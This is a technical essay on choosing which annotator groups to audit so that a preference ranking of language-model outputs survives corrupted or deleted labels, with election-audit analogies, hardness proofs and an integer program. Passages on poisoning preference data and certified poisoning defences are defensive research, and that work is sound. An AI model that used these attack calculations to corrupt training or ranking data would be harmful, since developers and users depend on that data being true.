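A developer who wants to preserve the whole order of m options might expect to check every pair. In fact, checking the m − 1 pairs of neighbours is enough. If the true order is A, B, C, D, and after the attack A is still ahead of B, B of C, and C of D, nothing has moved. Any changed ranking must therefore reverse or tie at least one pair of neighbours. The audits protect the order exactly when the test holds for each of these pairs, with the higher option in the place of w and the lower one in the place of c. (This extension from winners to whole orders is again a derivation, and it assumes that the full count has no ties.)

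Protecting the winner also takes m − 1 checks, one for each rival, but the whole order is harder to protect because neighbours can be very close. In the six-group example, B leads C by only 10 points. Deleting G2 reduces that lead by 10 and produces a tie, while deleting G3 or G5 reduces it by 30 or 45 and puts C ahead, so the developer has to audit all three. Deleting any of the other three groups doesn't reduce B's lead, so three audits are enough, whereas protecting A's first place against deletion took none.

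To guarantee the ranking against relabelling, the developer has to audit all six groups. Even G6, where C already beats B by 50 to 5, could move the margin another 55 points toward C by giving C the other half of its labels.

Margins this thin are common in comparisons of AI systems. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two language models. Dropping 0.003% of the preferences changed the top-ranked model. Rankings from MT-bench, another set of comparisons, were notably more robust. They think this is probably because MT-bench uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts.

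It may be better to leave nearly tied options unordered. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) examines the Kemeny median, a ranking that disagrees as little as possible with the individual votes. When voters are nearly indifferent between all the items, a small change in the votes can completely reverse this ranking. The paper recommends "bucket rankings", which tie items that are hard to separate. In our example, the developer could report A first and tie B and C below it, and the four audits that protect A would then be enough.

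To guarantee which options are in a bucket such as the top five, the developer has to compare each option inside it with each option outside it. The neighbours shortcut does not work here because an attacker might raise any outsider above any insider. Huang and colleagues also reduce the problem to these pairs. Their scores come from a Bradley–Terry fit, where dropping a label does not subtract a fixed number of points, so they approximate the worst set of labels and then refit the scores without it. Any reversal they find is real, but they may miss some, whereas the sorting test misses none when scores add up by group.

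### How much corruption any ranking can survive

We can rewrite the relabelling test without using damages. Suppose the attacker corrupts a set of groups that hold n_S labels between them. At worst, these groups put c ahead of w by n_S × h points. So w survives exactly when

the lead of w over c in all the other groups > n_S × h.

In our example, the four audited groups put A ahead of B by 215 and ahead of C by 225. The other two groups have 200 labels between them, so A wins whatever they report.

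No label can give w a lead of more than h points over c, so w's lead in the uncorrupted groups is at most h times the number of labels they hold. This means w can survive only if the corrupted groups hold less than half of all the labels. This limit applies even if every honest annotator puts w first and c last. Audits can't raise it, but they help by restricting which groups the attacker can corrupt.

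The limit is stricter for a complete ranking. In the groups that the attacker leaves alone, each of the m − 1 leads between neighbouring options must exceed n_S × h. These leads add up to the lead of the first option over the last, which is at most h points per label. The untouched groups must therefore hold more than m − 1 times as many labels as the corrupted ones, so **a complete ranking of m options can survive relabelling only if the corrupted groups hold less than 1/m of the labels**. An attacker with a tenth of the labels could break a complete ranking of ten responses, however strongly the honest annotators agree.

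For three options under Borda, a unanimous ranking reaches this limit. Each honest label gives every option a one-point lead over the next, while a corrupted label can instead put the lower option two points ahead, so the order survives as long as less than a third of the labels are corrupt. With six equal groups and k = 2, the attacker can corrupt exactly a third, which is too many. In this case, the developer can't guarantee a complete order of three options with fewer than five audits, whatever the scoring rule or the true labels.

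### Running the test on labels that may be false

So far we have used the true tallies, but a developer sees only the labels they receive, some of which may already be false. The relabelling test also works on the received labels.

Suppose that audited groups supply their true labels and that at most k of the other groups are corrupt. Then changing the labels of at most k unaudited groups would restore the true labels. If no change to the labels of at most k unaudited groups alters the observed ranking, that ranking is the true one, even if the developer doesn't know which groups are corrupt.

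Election auditors have long used the same reasoning. *A Sharper discrepancy measure for post-election audits* (Stark, 2008) bounds the error in a precinct by the winner's reported votes minus the loser's, plus the number of ballots. This is the relabelling damage for plurality, calculated from the reported count. The reported winner can be wrong only if the errors in that winner's favour add up to at least the reported margin over some rival.

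Stark applied the method to the 2006 US Senate race in Minnesota, which Amy Klobuchar apparently won by 443,196 votes. No single precinct could account for more than 0.97% of the margin over any rival, so Klobuchar would still have won even if 100 of the 4,123 precincts had reported entirely false counts. A developer with six vendors lacks this protection because each vendor holds so much of the data.

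Stark's ballot count is an upper limit on the valid ballots in each precinct. A developer needs a similar limit for each group, such as the number of labels its contract specifies. If a vendor could have withheld some true labels, the number delivered may be too small to use as n_i.

For each precinct, Stark expresses the possible error as a share of the margin over each rival and takes the largest share, then adds these shares across precincts. This is safe but can be too cautious, because it allows the attacker to help different rivals in different groups. In the six-group example, G5 could remove 140/260 = 54% of A's lead over C, and G6 could remove 140/250 = 56% of A's lead over B. These add up to 110%, so the developer would have to audit a fifth group. Our test keeps the rivals separate and shows that four audits are enough.

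A similar test exists for poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains many classifiers on different parts of a dataset and has them vote on each prediction. It certifies a prediction if the maximum damages from the parts open to attack add up to no more than the winner's margin, with an adjustment for ties.

These certificates show that an attacker could not have changed the result. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that this is weaker than showing that the result is correct. Here, the certificate shows that the annotators' true labels produce the same ranking, but the annotators may still have preferred a confident, wrong answer to a hesitant, right one.

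An attacker who cannot change the ranking may still prevent the developer from certifying it. Suppose five groups each prefer A to B by 70 labels to 30, and the attacker can corrupt one group. A leads by 200 labels, and corrupting one group can cut that lead by at most 140, so A stays ahead without any audits. If the attacker makes one group favour B unanimously, A's lead falls to 60. The developer then can't tell whether A won, because corruption in any one of the other four groups could have added up to 140 to A's lead. To rule this out, the true ranking has to survive an attack on 2k groups, because the developer must allow for k corrupted groups in addition to the k that the attacker has already corrupted.

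### Why deletion is different

The certificate works because rewriting is reversible. If the attacker can turn the true labels into the observed ones by rewriting some groups, then rewriting the same groups can turn the observed labels back into the true ones. Deleting more groups can't undo a deletion, because the developer would have to add back labels it has never seen.

Suppose two groups each vote 100 to 0 for A, and four groups each vote 60 to 40 for B. A wins by 360 to 240. If the attacker deletes the first two groups, B leads by 240 to 160. Deleting any remaining group cuts B's lead by only 20 votes, so B passes the deletion test with k = 2, even though the true winner is A.

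A developer who notices that two groups are missing can get a valid answer by treating their labels as unknown. All 200 missing labels could favour A, which would overturn B's lead of 80, so the developer should not certify B. Certifying B would have been safe if its remaining lead had been more than 200, provided that the other groups' labels were genuine.

### When an audit changes a tally

An audit that corrects a group's labels changes the margins and may change the apparent winner, so the developer has to rerun the test on the corrected totals. Correcting only some of the corrupt groups can produce a new false winner. An example in *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* has two districts with seven votes each for candidate a and three districts with three votes each for candidate b, so a should win by 14 to 9. The attacker gives all 14 of a's votes to a third candidate, p. If the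 defender then recounts only one of the two altered districts, a and p have seven votes each and b wins with nine.

Something similar can happen in our six groups if the attacker makes every label in G1 and G2 favour B, and the developer audits the other four groups and finds nothing wrong. The observed totals are 210 for A, 295 for B and 95 for C. B appears to lead A by 85, but an attack on either unaudited group could have shifted the margin by 200 points, so the test fails.

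The developer then audits G1 and restores its true tally of 80, 10 and 10. A now leads B by 290 to 205, with C on 105, so the developer has to recalculate the damages with A as the winner. Only G2 is left, and because it already gives B every label, it can't do any more damage to A's lead over B. It could reduce A's lead over C by 100 points, but that lead is 185. The developer can therefore certify A as the true winner, even though G2 is still false. The developer can't certify that B is ahead of C, because B leads by only 100 points and G2 could account for 200.

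If k limits the total number of corrupt groups, including any the developer later audits, each corrupt group the developer finds reduces the number that can remain. If k = 2 and the developer finds one corrupt group, it only has to allow for one more.

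## How hard is it to find such a set of audits?

A developer can check whether a given set of audits works by sorting. Finding a set that works means choosing at least one group from every set of at most k groups whose corruption would change the outcome if nothing were audited. The attacker can corrupt any such set that the audits miss entirely, and no other attack would change the outcome.

For the six vendors in the first section, with deletion and k = 2, the list has two pairs: vendors 1 and 2, and vendors 3 and 4. The developer can audit either vendor from each pair, so four choices of two audits work. For the six groups in the last section, with relabelling, the list has fourteen of the fifteen pairs, all but G5 and G6. The developer needs four audits to include at least one group from every pair on that list.

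This is the hitting-set problem, in which we are given a collection of sets and must choose b elements so that every set contains at least one of them. Hitting set is NP-complete, but the defence problem could still be easy, because its lists come from tallies of labels and might have some structure that makes them easy to hit. To prove the defence problem hard, we have to start from an arbitrary collection of sets and build an election whose successful attacks match it.

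### An election built from a hitting-set problem

Yin and colleagues did this for plurality with deleted groups. In their example, the problem is to decide whether any one of the elements 1, 2 and 3 belongs to all three of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2}.

The construction has one voter group for each element, one rival for each set, and a winner, w. Every group gives w one vote. Each rival gets one vote from every group except those whose elements are in its set.

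| Votes for | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival {1, 2} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival {2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival {2} | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each rival therefore trails w by one vote in every group in its set and ties with w in all other groups. It draws level with w overall if the attacker can delete every group in that set.

The developer audits one group, and the attacker deletes the other two. If the developer audits group 2, w has one vote left and every rival has none. If the developer audits group 1, the attacker deletes groups 2 and 3, and two of the rivals tie with w. Auditing group 3 fails the same way. So the developer can protect w only by auditing group 2, which is also the only element that hits all three sets.

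The same construction works for any collection of sets. With n elements and b audits, the attacker can delete all n − b unaudited groups. A fast algorithm for the defence problem would therefore solve every hitting-set problem quickly. The sorting test quickly checks any proposed set of audits, so the defence problem is also in NP and therefore NP-complete. Waiting until after the attack to audit does not avoid this difficulty. *A Parameterized Perspective on Attacking and Defending Elections* (2020) finds that protecting a plurality election by recounting districts is NP-complete even in fairly simple settings.

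The tallies in this construction are tiny, so its hardness doesn't come from large numbers of labels. But it needs a separate rival option for every set, and an attacker who can corrupt every group the developer hasn't audited. It doesn't cover a developer who has only three options to rank, or who faces an attacker able to reach only two vendors, and real developers may be in either position.

### One corrupt group, or two

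If the attacker can corrupt only one group, the problem is easy. The developer has to audit every group that could carry out a successful attack alone. If there are more than b such groups, no defence exists. In the six-group example, no single group can move A out of first place, even by relabelling, so protecting A's position requires no audits when k = 1. Protecting the complete order still requires auditing all six groups, because any one of them could erase B's narrow lead over C.

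When k = 2 and the developer has audited every group that can succeed alone, a successful attack must corrupt two groups. We can draw each group as a point and join two points by a line if corrupting both groups changes the outcome. The developer then needs b points that together touch every line. This is the vertex-cover problem, which is also NP-complete.

The hardness proof again requires that any such drawing can come from real tallies, and a small change to Yin and colleagues' construction shows that it can. This derivation is given here and is not a published theorem. The modified construction has one group for each point and one rival for each line. Every group gives w one label. A rival gets no label from the two groups at the ends of its line and one label from every other group, so w leads it by two. Deleting both of those groups produces a tie, while deleting any other pair leaves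 w ahead by at least one. A set of audits therefore works exactly when it touches every line.

The defence problem is NP-complete even at k = 2 if the number of options can grow with the number of groups. The proof turns a graph with sixty points and a hundred lines into an election with sixty groups and 101 options. A comparison of a few responses would not have that many options, but a public leaderboard of language models could.

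Protecting a complete order is just as hard. We give each line a pair of neighbours in the ranking instead of its own rival to w, and a group favours the higher neighbour by one label if it is at an end of that line. Deleting the groups at both ends then ties the two neighbours, and no other pair of deletions ties or reverses them.

### Two options, or three

With only two options, there is one rival and so one list of damages. The developer should audit the b groups with the largest damages, because replacing any of them with a less damaging group never weakens the attack. This holds for both deletion and relabelling, and for any k.

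This rule can fail when there is a third option, because the groups that matter most against one rival may matter least against the other. In the six-group example with relabelling, a developer worried only about B would audit G1, G2, G4 and G6, the groups with the four largest damages in B's column. An attacker could then make C win by corrupting the other two groups. A developer worried only about C would audit G1, G2, G3 and G5, and the attacker could then make B win. Auditing G1 to G4 works, although these are not the top four groups for either rival.

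Dey and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* that this conflict is enough to make the problem intractable with three options, for every scoring rule and for the Condorcet rule. They start from k-Sum, the problem of deciding whether a list contains a given number of entries that add up to a target. A small plurality example with invented numbers illustrates the idea.

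Suppose we want to know whether two of the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 9 add up to 8. We create one group for each number a, in which A gets 40 labels, B gets 20 − a and C gets 20 + a. We then add a fifth group that favours both of A's rivals.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2 | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| For 3 | 40 | 17 | 23 |
| For 5 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| For 9 | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| Fifth | 0 | 47 | 31 |
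| Total | 160 | 108 | 130 |

The developer can audit two groups, and the attacker can delete two. The attacker has no reason to delete the fifth group, where A has no labels at all. If the developer audits two of the number groups, the attacker deletes the other two. Let s be the sum of the two audited numbers. The remaining labels are

A: 80, B: 87 − s, C: 71 + s.

A stays ahead of B only if s, the sum of the two audited numbers, is more than 7, and ahead of C only if s is less than 9. The audits therefore work exactly when s is 8, so the developer has to find 3 and 5. If the developer audits 2 and 5, A and B tie at 80. If the developer audits 5 and 9, C wins 85 to 80.

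Auditing the fifth group does not help, because the attacker can then choose which unaudited number group survives beside the audited number group. The audits would work only if every possible choice gave a sum of 8, and then a suitable pair already existed.

With longer lists and larger numbers, the developer faces an arbitrary k-Sum problem, which is NP-complete. The same construction works for complete orders of three options. One lead separates first place from second and the other separates second from third, and the order survives only if the audited numbers sum exactly to the target.

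### How many labels would it take?

k-Sum is easy when the numbers are small. A computer can go through the list once, keeping a table of the totals it can reach with one number, two numbers and so on. The work grows with the size of the target, and the table is short for a target of 8 or even 80,000. Sixty numbers have about 10¹⁸ subsets, and the table would be about as long as a list of those subsets only if the numbers were about that large. In an election, each group would need roughly a billion billion labels.

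The theorem permits such groups because complexity theory measures the size of an input by its written length, and a count written in binary is short. A count of one million labels takes 20 binary digits. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, use the term "succinct representation" for listing each kind of vote once, with the number of people who cast it. Dey and colleagues' three-option result depends on this representation.

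With realistic numbers of labels and a small, fixed number of options, a developer can extend the table of totals to the defence problem, as the next section explains. The table needs one cell for each combination of damage totals that leaves the winner ahead. In the six-group example, A leads by 250 and 260, so the table has at most 250 × 260 = 65,000 cells. With ten rivals, each 250 labels behind, it would have about 10²⁴. The three-option theorem therefore doesn't prevent a developer from solving the problem for three responses, but the difficulty still depends heavily on the number of options.

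### When k and b are small

Some problems are hard in general but manageable if one feature of the input is small. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time

f(p) × (a fixed power of the input's size),

where p is the small feature, or parameter, and f can be any function, even one that grows very fast. Trying every set of b audits does not qualify, because the power rises with b. With ten audits, doubling the number of groups multiplies the number of sets by more than a thousand.

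In the journal version of the paper, Dey, Misra and colleagues (2021) state that the defence problem is fixed-parameter tractable when k and b are both parameters, again for every scoring rule and the Condorcet rule. For scoring rules, this follows from the hitting-set view. The developer finds any successful attack, which takes only sorting. At least one of the attack's k or fewer groups has to be audited, so the developer tries auditing each in turn and repeats the search with one fewer audit left. This gives at most k^b branches, however many groups or options there are. With k = 5 and b = 10, that is about 9.8 million branches, compared with 75 billion ways to choose ten of sixty vendors.

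Dey and colleagues prove that the problem is W[2]-hard in b alone and in k alone. Researchers therefore do not expect an algorithm whose running time is polynomial apart from a factor that depends only on b or only on k. Hitting set, parameterised by the number of chosen elements, is a standard W[2]-complete problem. Yin and colleagues' construction turns b chosen elements into b audits, so it already implies the result for b under plurality. For k under plurality, the vertex-cover argument gives a stronger result. The problem is NP-complete at k = 2, so no such algorithm exists for k unless P = NP.

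A developer might instead try to shrink the problem before solving it. Suppose k = 2 and one group appears in more than b of the successful pairs. The developer must audit that group, because otherwise they would have to audit all its partners, which would take more than b audits. After these forced audits, each remaining group appears in at most b pairs, so b audits can deal with at most b² pairs. If more than b² pairs are left, no defence exists. With ten audits, the developer either learns that no defence exists or has at most 100 pairs left to deal with, however long the original list was.

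The problem left after fast preprocessing is called a kernel. Every fixed-parameter tractable problem has one, but it may be enormous. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Dey and colleagues prove that the defence problem has no polynomial kernel when k and b both vary, which means that no fast preprocessing can always reduce the problem to a size bounded by a fixed power of k and b. The pair-counting trick doesn't contradict this, since it fixes k at 2.

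### Rewritten labels are no easier

These hardness results concern deletion, but the k = 2 and three-option constructions both carry over to relabelling with one extra group, so large that the developer has to spend an audit on it. (These extensions are again derivations.)

Under plurality, w survives relabelling exactly when its lead over each rival in the uncorrupted groups exceeds the number of labels in the corrupted ones. In the k = 2 construction, we first make every group the same size, N labels, by adding labels for new options that each get one label in total. We then add a group of 2N labels, all for w. The developer has to audit this group, because corrupting it alone would make w lose.

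Any two of the other groups hold 2N labels between them, exactly as many as the large group gives w. The two amounts cancel. What remains is w's lead over each rival in the uncorrupted point groups, which is positive unless the attacker has corrupted both ends of that rival's line. The developer therefore has the same vertex-cover problem as before, with one more audit to spend. (The drawing needs at least four points, so that none of the new options can catch w.)

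The three-option example is even easier to convert, because its four number groups already hold 80 labels each. The conversion replaces the fifth group with one that gives 500 labels to A, 387 to B and 371 to C, and allows three audits instead of two. The developer has to use one of them on the large group. The attacker can then rewrite the two unaudited number groups, which hold 160 labels in total, in favour of either rival. A finishes with 580 labels. If s is the sum of the two audited numbers, B can reach 587 − s and C can reach 571 + s, so A again survives only if s is 8.

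### Groups whose members all agree

This result seems at first to contradict one by Chen and colleagues, who study individual voters with different weights. In our terms, a voter of weight 100 is a group of 100 annotators who all submit the same ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that if every voter costs the same to protect and the same to bribe, and the attacker only wants to stop the current winner from winning, the defence problem is in P for any fixed number of options.

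The proof classifies voters by preference order. Of two voters with the same order, the heavier one is at least as useful to the attacker whatever the attacker's plan, so the developer should protect the heavier one first. The developer then only has to decide how many voters to protect from each order. Three options allow six orders. With sixty unanimous groups, ten for each order, there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, combinations, and the developer can check each one by sorting.

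The relabelling version of the three-option construction also has an attacker who rewrites labels, three options, and groups that all cost the same, but its groups are internally divided, which seems to be the important difference. The four number groups are the same size, and each gives half its labels to A. They differ only in how the other half splits between B and C. An attacker promoting B can gain more labels from a group that splits 11 to 29 than from one that splits 18 to 22, while an attacker promoting C can gain fewer, so neither group is clearly the better one to audit. This dilemma never arises with unanimous groups that have the same order.

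This kind of shortcut also works when vendors aren't unanimous, as few will be. Suppose the groups fall into a few types, and the developer can order the groups within each type so that each does at least as much damage to every lead as the next. Then the developer again only needs to decide how many groups to audit from each type.

### Attackers with a budget

Limiting the attacker to k groups assumes that all groups are equally easy to corrupt. Bribing one manager may cost far less than breaking into a large vendor's server, so it may be more realistic to give the attacker a budget and each group a price for corrupting it.

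When groups have prices, sorting them no longer always finds the best attack. Suppose an attacker has 10 units of money. One group costs 6 and would reduce A's lead by 60, and two others cost 5 each and would reduce it by 50 each. If the attacker starts with the most damaging group, they can't afford another and reduce the lead by only 60, whereas buying the two cheaper groups would reduce it by 100. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit, and it is NP-complete. Faliszewski and colleagues had already found the same increase in difficulty for bribery. Under plurality with weighted voters, finding the best bribes is easy when voters don't have individual prices and NP-complete when they do.

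For the developer, this means that even checking a set of audits is hard. Chen and colleagues prove that with weights and separate prices for protecting and bribing each voter, the defence problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the class of problems with a choice followed by a reply. It stays that hard with only two options. Their results vary sharply with the details:

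| Number of options | Voters | Attacker wants any other winner | Attacker wants one chosen winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | weighted, separate prices | second level, complete | second level, complete |
| fixed | weighted, equal prices | in P | co-NP-hard |
| fixed | unweighted, separate prices | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| fixed | unweighted, same price to protect and bribe | in P | in P |
| unlimited | weighted, equal prices | NP-complete | second level, hard |
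| unlimited | unweighted, equal prices | open | second level, hard |

Except in the fully priced case, the hardness results for an unlimited number of options are for approval-style rules, where every voter gives one point each to a fixed number of options.

The third and fourth rows show why it matters whether voters have separate prices for bribery and protection. In Chen and colleagues' hard cases with unweighted voters, the voters who cost more to protect cost less to bribe, so the developer has to weigh one price against the other, much as it weighs B against C in the three-option example. If each voter has one price for both, this conflict disappears because the cheapest voters to bribe are also the cheapest to protect.

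Charging the same fee for every vendor, as an auditor might well do, does not make the problem easier. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) shows this through a knapsack game. One player forbids a limited number of items, each at the same cost. The other packs the remaining items, each with a weight and a profit, and tries to reach a target profit within a weight limit. The game is still complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Earlier proofs had needed different costs for forbidding different items, and equal costs could have made the game easier, since the ordinary knapsack problem becomes easy if all the weights or all the profits are equal.

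The problem in their paper translates directly to this one, although the paper is not about elections. Items become annotator groups, weight becomes the price of corrupting a group, profit becomes the damage, and the target becomes the winner's lead. Adding a group that favours the rival can bring the lead to the right size. So once the attacker has a budget and groups have prices, the developer's problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even with only two options and the same fee for every audit.

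As with k-Sum, these proofs use very large numbers. If prices and damages are modest whole numbers, a table again finds the attacker's best purchase quickly, which brings the problem back into NP, though it may still be hard. Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues examined three versions of the bilevel knapsack problem in *A Study on the Computational Complexity of the Bilevel Knapsack Problem*, the source of the knapsack result that Chen and colleagues use. When the numbers are written in unary, so that a large number makes a long input, two of the versions can be solved in polynomial time and the third is NP-complete.

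### Attackers with a favourite

So far, the attacker has succeeded by producing any change. Stopping an attacker who wants one particular option to win can take fewer audits, because fewer attacks achieve that. With the six vendors in the first section, an attacker who wants C to win by deleting two vendors has to delete vendors 3 and 4, so auditing vendor 3 is enough. Protecting A from both rivals takes two audits.

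But the developer's calculation becomes harder when the attacker wants to install a particular option, C. To dislodge w, the attacker needs only one rival to catch up, and the developer can check for that by sorting. To install C, the attacker has to put it ahead of every other option, and a deletion that helps C against A may hurt it against B. According to earlier work that Yin and colleagues cite, deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-complete for plurality with deleted groups.

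Yin and colleagues prove that defending against an attacker who wants a particular option to win is co-NP-hard. Co-NP is the class of problems where a computer can quickly check evidence for a "no" answer, while NP is the class where it can do so for a "yes" answer. Unless the two classes are the same, which most researchers doubt, there is no general way to give a short, quickly checkable proof that a set of audits is good enough. With weighted voters and a fixed number of options, the problem can be co-NP-hard even when the defender has no budget for audits. Chen and colleagues take this result from earlier work on bribery, and it applies to any scoring rule that distinguishes between places below first, such as Borda with three options.

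Chen and colleagues show that, with many options, the problem reaches the second level even if all voters have the same weight and the same prices. Their proof uses a rule in which each voter gives one point to each of four options, and it extends to rules where each voter gives points to more than four. They leave open whether the result holds for one, two or three.

A developer can avoid this difficulty by defending against any change of winner. This stronger guarantee also covers attacks that install a favourite, because they remove the true winner, and sorting is enough to check it. However, it may require some audits that would be unnecessary against an attacker with a known favourite.

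### Blocking every solution

The pattern behind these results is more general than voting. Grüne and Wulf (2025), in *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions*, study problems of the form

is there a set B of at most k elements such that every solution S contains an element of B?

Here k is the blocker's budget, which we call b. One of the paper's examples is removing a few connections from a network so that no round trip can visit every point exactly once. If we take "solutions" to mean successful attacks, the paper's question is the defence problem.

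They consider problems where finding even one solution is already NP-complete, such as knapsack and the travelling salesman problem. For all the problems on their list, using few elements to block every solution is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and they show that this follows from a property the problems share. This is consistent with the results for an attacker who has a budget or a favourite. When finding a solution is easy, Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues note that the blocking problem stays in NP and is usually NP-complete. The developer's problem is also NP-complete when the attacker can corrupt any k groups and wants any change.

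Many organisations solve large NP-complete problems by writing them as integer programs, which are lists of linear constraints on whole-number variables, and giving them to standard software. Grüne and Wulf point out that a problem complete for the second level has no integer program of reasonable size unless the second level collapses into NP, which experts think unlikely. The basic defence problem for scoring rules is in NP, so it has an integer program of reasonable size. A developer who models the attacker as k corrupt groups, rather than as a budget to spend on groups with different prices, can therefore use standard software to look for the audits.

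## How can an audit set be computed in practice?

A developer with twelve annotator groups can try every set of audits. There are at most 924 ways to choose a given number of groups from twelve, and checking each set takes one sort per rival. With a hundred groups, there are 75,287,520 ways to choose five. The methods below avoid most of that work because when the sorting test rejects a set, it also produces an attack that defeats that set.

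### Branching on an attack

*A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* gives a search algorithm that finds a successful attack, audits one of its groups, and repeats with one fewer audit available. If an attack still succeeds when no audits are left, the search goes back to the last choice and tries the next group in that attack. If every choice fails, no set of b audits works.

The six groups of the earlier example illustrate the search, with relabelling, k = 2 and b = 4. A leads B by 250 and C by 260. The search checks B first and tries the more damaging group first.

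| Audited so far | Attack found | Damage | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | G1 and G2, for B | 335 | audit G1 |
| G1 | G2 and G4, for B | 320 | audit G2 |
| G1, G2 | G4 and G6, for B | 295 | audit G4 |
| G1, G2, G4 | G6 and G3, for B | 265 | audit G6 |
| G1, G2, G4, G6 | G3 and G5, for C | 295 | go back, audit G3 instead |
| G1, G2, G4, G3 | none | | stop |

With k = 3 and b = 5, the search reaches at most k^b = 3⁵ = 243 endpoints and runs at most 364 sorting tests, including those at intermediate steps.

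However, the bound grows quickly. With k = 10 and b = 20, it is 10²⁰, which is more than the 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 20 of 60 vendors.

For small k, the developer can do better by first listing all the successful attacks. A hundred groups have only about 162,000 sets of three. Once the list exists, the task is an ordinary hitting-set problem. *Faster parameterized algorithm for 3-Hitting Set* (2025) solves it in time proportional to 2.0409^b, apart from a polynomial factor in the input size. For twenty audits, 2.0409²⁰ is about 1.6 million, while 3²⁰ is about 3.5 billion.

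### Auditing the whole attack

A developer who is willing to audit some extra groups can skip the branching. Whenever the test finds a successful attack, they audit every group in it and run the test again, until no attack succeeds.

This method uses at most k times the minimum number of audits. Each new attack involves only unaudited groups, so no two attacks share a group. Any audit set that works must therefore include a different group for each attack, while this method audits at most k groups per attack. *Efficient Constant-Factor Approximate Enumeration of Minimal Subsets for Monotone Properties* (2020) notes that the same guarantee is known for hitting-set problems in which elements have different weights, so a developer who pays different fees for different audits can get it too.

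In the six-group example, the test first finds G1 and G2, then G4 and G6, and then G3 and G5. The developer therefore audits all six groups, although four would be enough. The three attacks still prove that two audits are too few.

It makes sense to try removing audits afterwards. If the developer removes G6 and then G5, the test still passes, and the remaining four audits are the fewest possible. But if they remove G1 first, they have to keep the other five, because G1 forms a successful attack with each of them.

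### One rival at a time

Li, Jiang and Wu (2017), in *Protecting Elections with Minimal Resource Consumption*, divide the problem by rival instead. They study plurality under deletion and look for the fewest groups to protect so that the winner doesn't change. Their attacker can delete any number of unprotected groups, so the developer doesn't need to choose a value for k.

The algorithm takes the rivals one by one. For each rival, it audits groups in order of the winner's lead over that rival, largest first, until the rival can no longer win. It keeps those audits when it moves to the next rival. Stopping any single rival takes no more audits than the smallest full audit set contains, because that set must stop this rival too. With m options there are m − 1 rivals, so the total is at most m − 1 times the minimum.

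In the six-group example, auditing one group is enough to keep A ahead, even if the attacker can delete any number of unaudited groups. If the developer audits G1, the attacker's best option for B is to delete every group except G1 and G5, which leaves A ahead by 125 to 60. The same happens for C with G1 and G6.

The idea also works for relabelling with a fixed k, since auditing the groups with the largest damages first is optimal against one rival. This extension is derived here and is not one of Li and colleagues' results. In our example, stopping B requires auditing G1, G2, G4 and G6, and stopping C then requires adding G3, for a total of five groups. A developer can run both this method and the previous one and keep the smaller set, which is at most min(k, m − 1) times the minimum size.

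Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on random tallies with up to 15 options, including elections with 50 groups, and averaged each result over 50 samples. The algorithm used fewer audits than random selection or a rule that protected the groups with the most votes for the winner, and came close to the exact minimum. They computed that minimum for comparison, which suggests that exact answers are feasible for a few dozen vendors, at least on random data.

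### An exact integer program

Standard optimisation software can find the smallest set of audits if we write the problem as linear constraints. The sorting test isn't linear as it stands, because it limits the k largest damages, and which groups those are depends on the audits. We could write a separate constraint for every possible attack, but with sixty groups and k = 5 that would take about 5.5 million constraints for each rival.

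There is a much shorter way. Let x_i be 1 if the developer audits group i and 0 otherwise. For each rival c, let d_i(c) be the damage from group i and M(c) the winner's margin. The program is to minimise

x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n

subject, for every rival c and group i, to

k·λ_c + Σ_i u_ic ≤ M(c) − 1

u_ic ≥ d_i(c)·(1 − x_i) − λ_c

u_ic ≥ 0 and λ_c ≥ 0.

The software chooses λ and u along with the audits. The 1 in M(c) − 1 rules out ties when all scores are whole numbers.

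This works because λ_c acts as a threshold that splits the damage from each group into a part up to λ_c and a part above it. If an attacker corrupts k groups, the parts up to the threshold add up to at most k·λ_c, and the u_ic cover the parts above it. The left side of the first constraint is therefore at least the damage from any k unaudited groups, so if it stays below M(c), no attack succeeds.

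The program also doesn't require unnecessary audits. Suppose we set λ_c to the kth largest damage among the unaudited groups, or to zero if that damage is negative or there are fewer than k such groups. The left side then equals the sum of the k largest damages, with negative ones counted as zero, so the constraint can be satisfied whenever the sorting test passes.

In the six-group example, auditing G1 to G4 leaves damages of 95 and 140 against B. With λ = 95, the left side is 2 × 95 + 45 = 235, which is within the limit of 249. If the developer leaves G3 and G5 unaudited instead, the damages against C are 155 and 140. No threshold brings the left side below 295, which exceeds the limit of 259.

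The attacker chooses a number y_i between 0 and 1 for each group, adding up to at most k, to maximize the sum of d_i(c)·(1 − x_i)·y_i. As *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) explains for a similar pricing problem, the best choice sets y_i = 1 for the largest coefficients and 0 for the rest, so the attacker gains nothing from attacking fractions of a group. By linear programming duality, this maximum equals a minimum over λ and u.

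The swap helps because a constraint that keeps the maximum below M(c) must hold for every attack, while one that keeps the equal minimum below M(c) needs only one suitable choice of λ and u. This technique is routine in robust optimisation, the search for plans that still work when a limited number of inputs go wrong. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the same step for a general linear constraint. Its application to audits is derived here.

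With sixty groups and ten options, the program has 60 yes-or-no variables, 549 ordinary ones, and 549 constraints, not counting the requirements that variables be nonnegative. Solving it may still take a long time in hard cases, because the problem is NP-complete. Solvers work with rounded numbers, so the developer should check the final answer with the sorting test.

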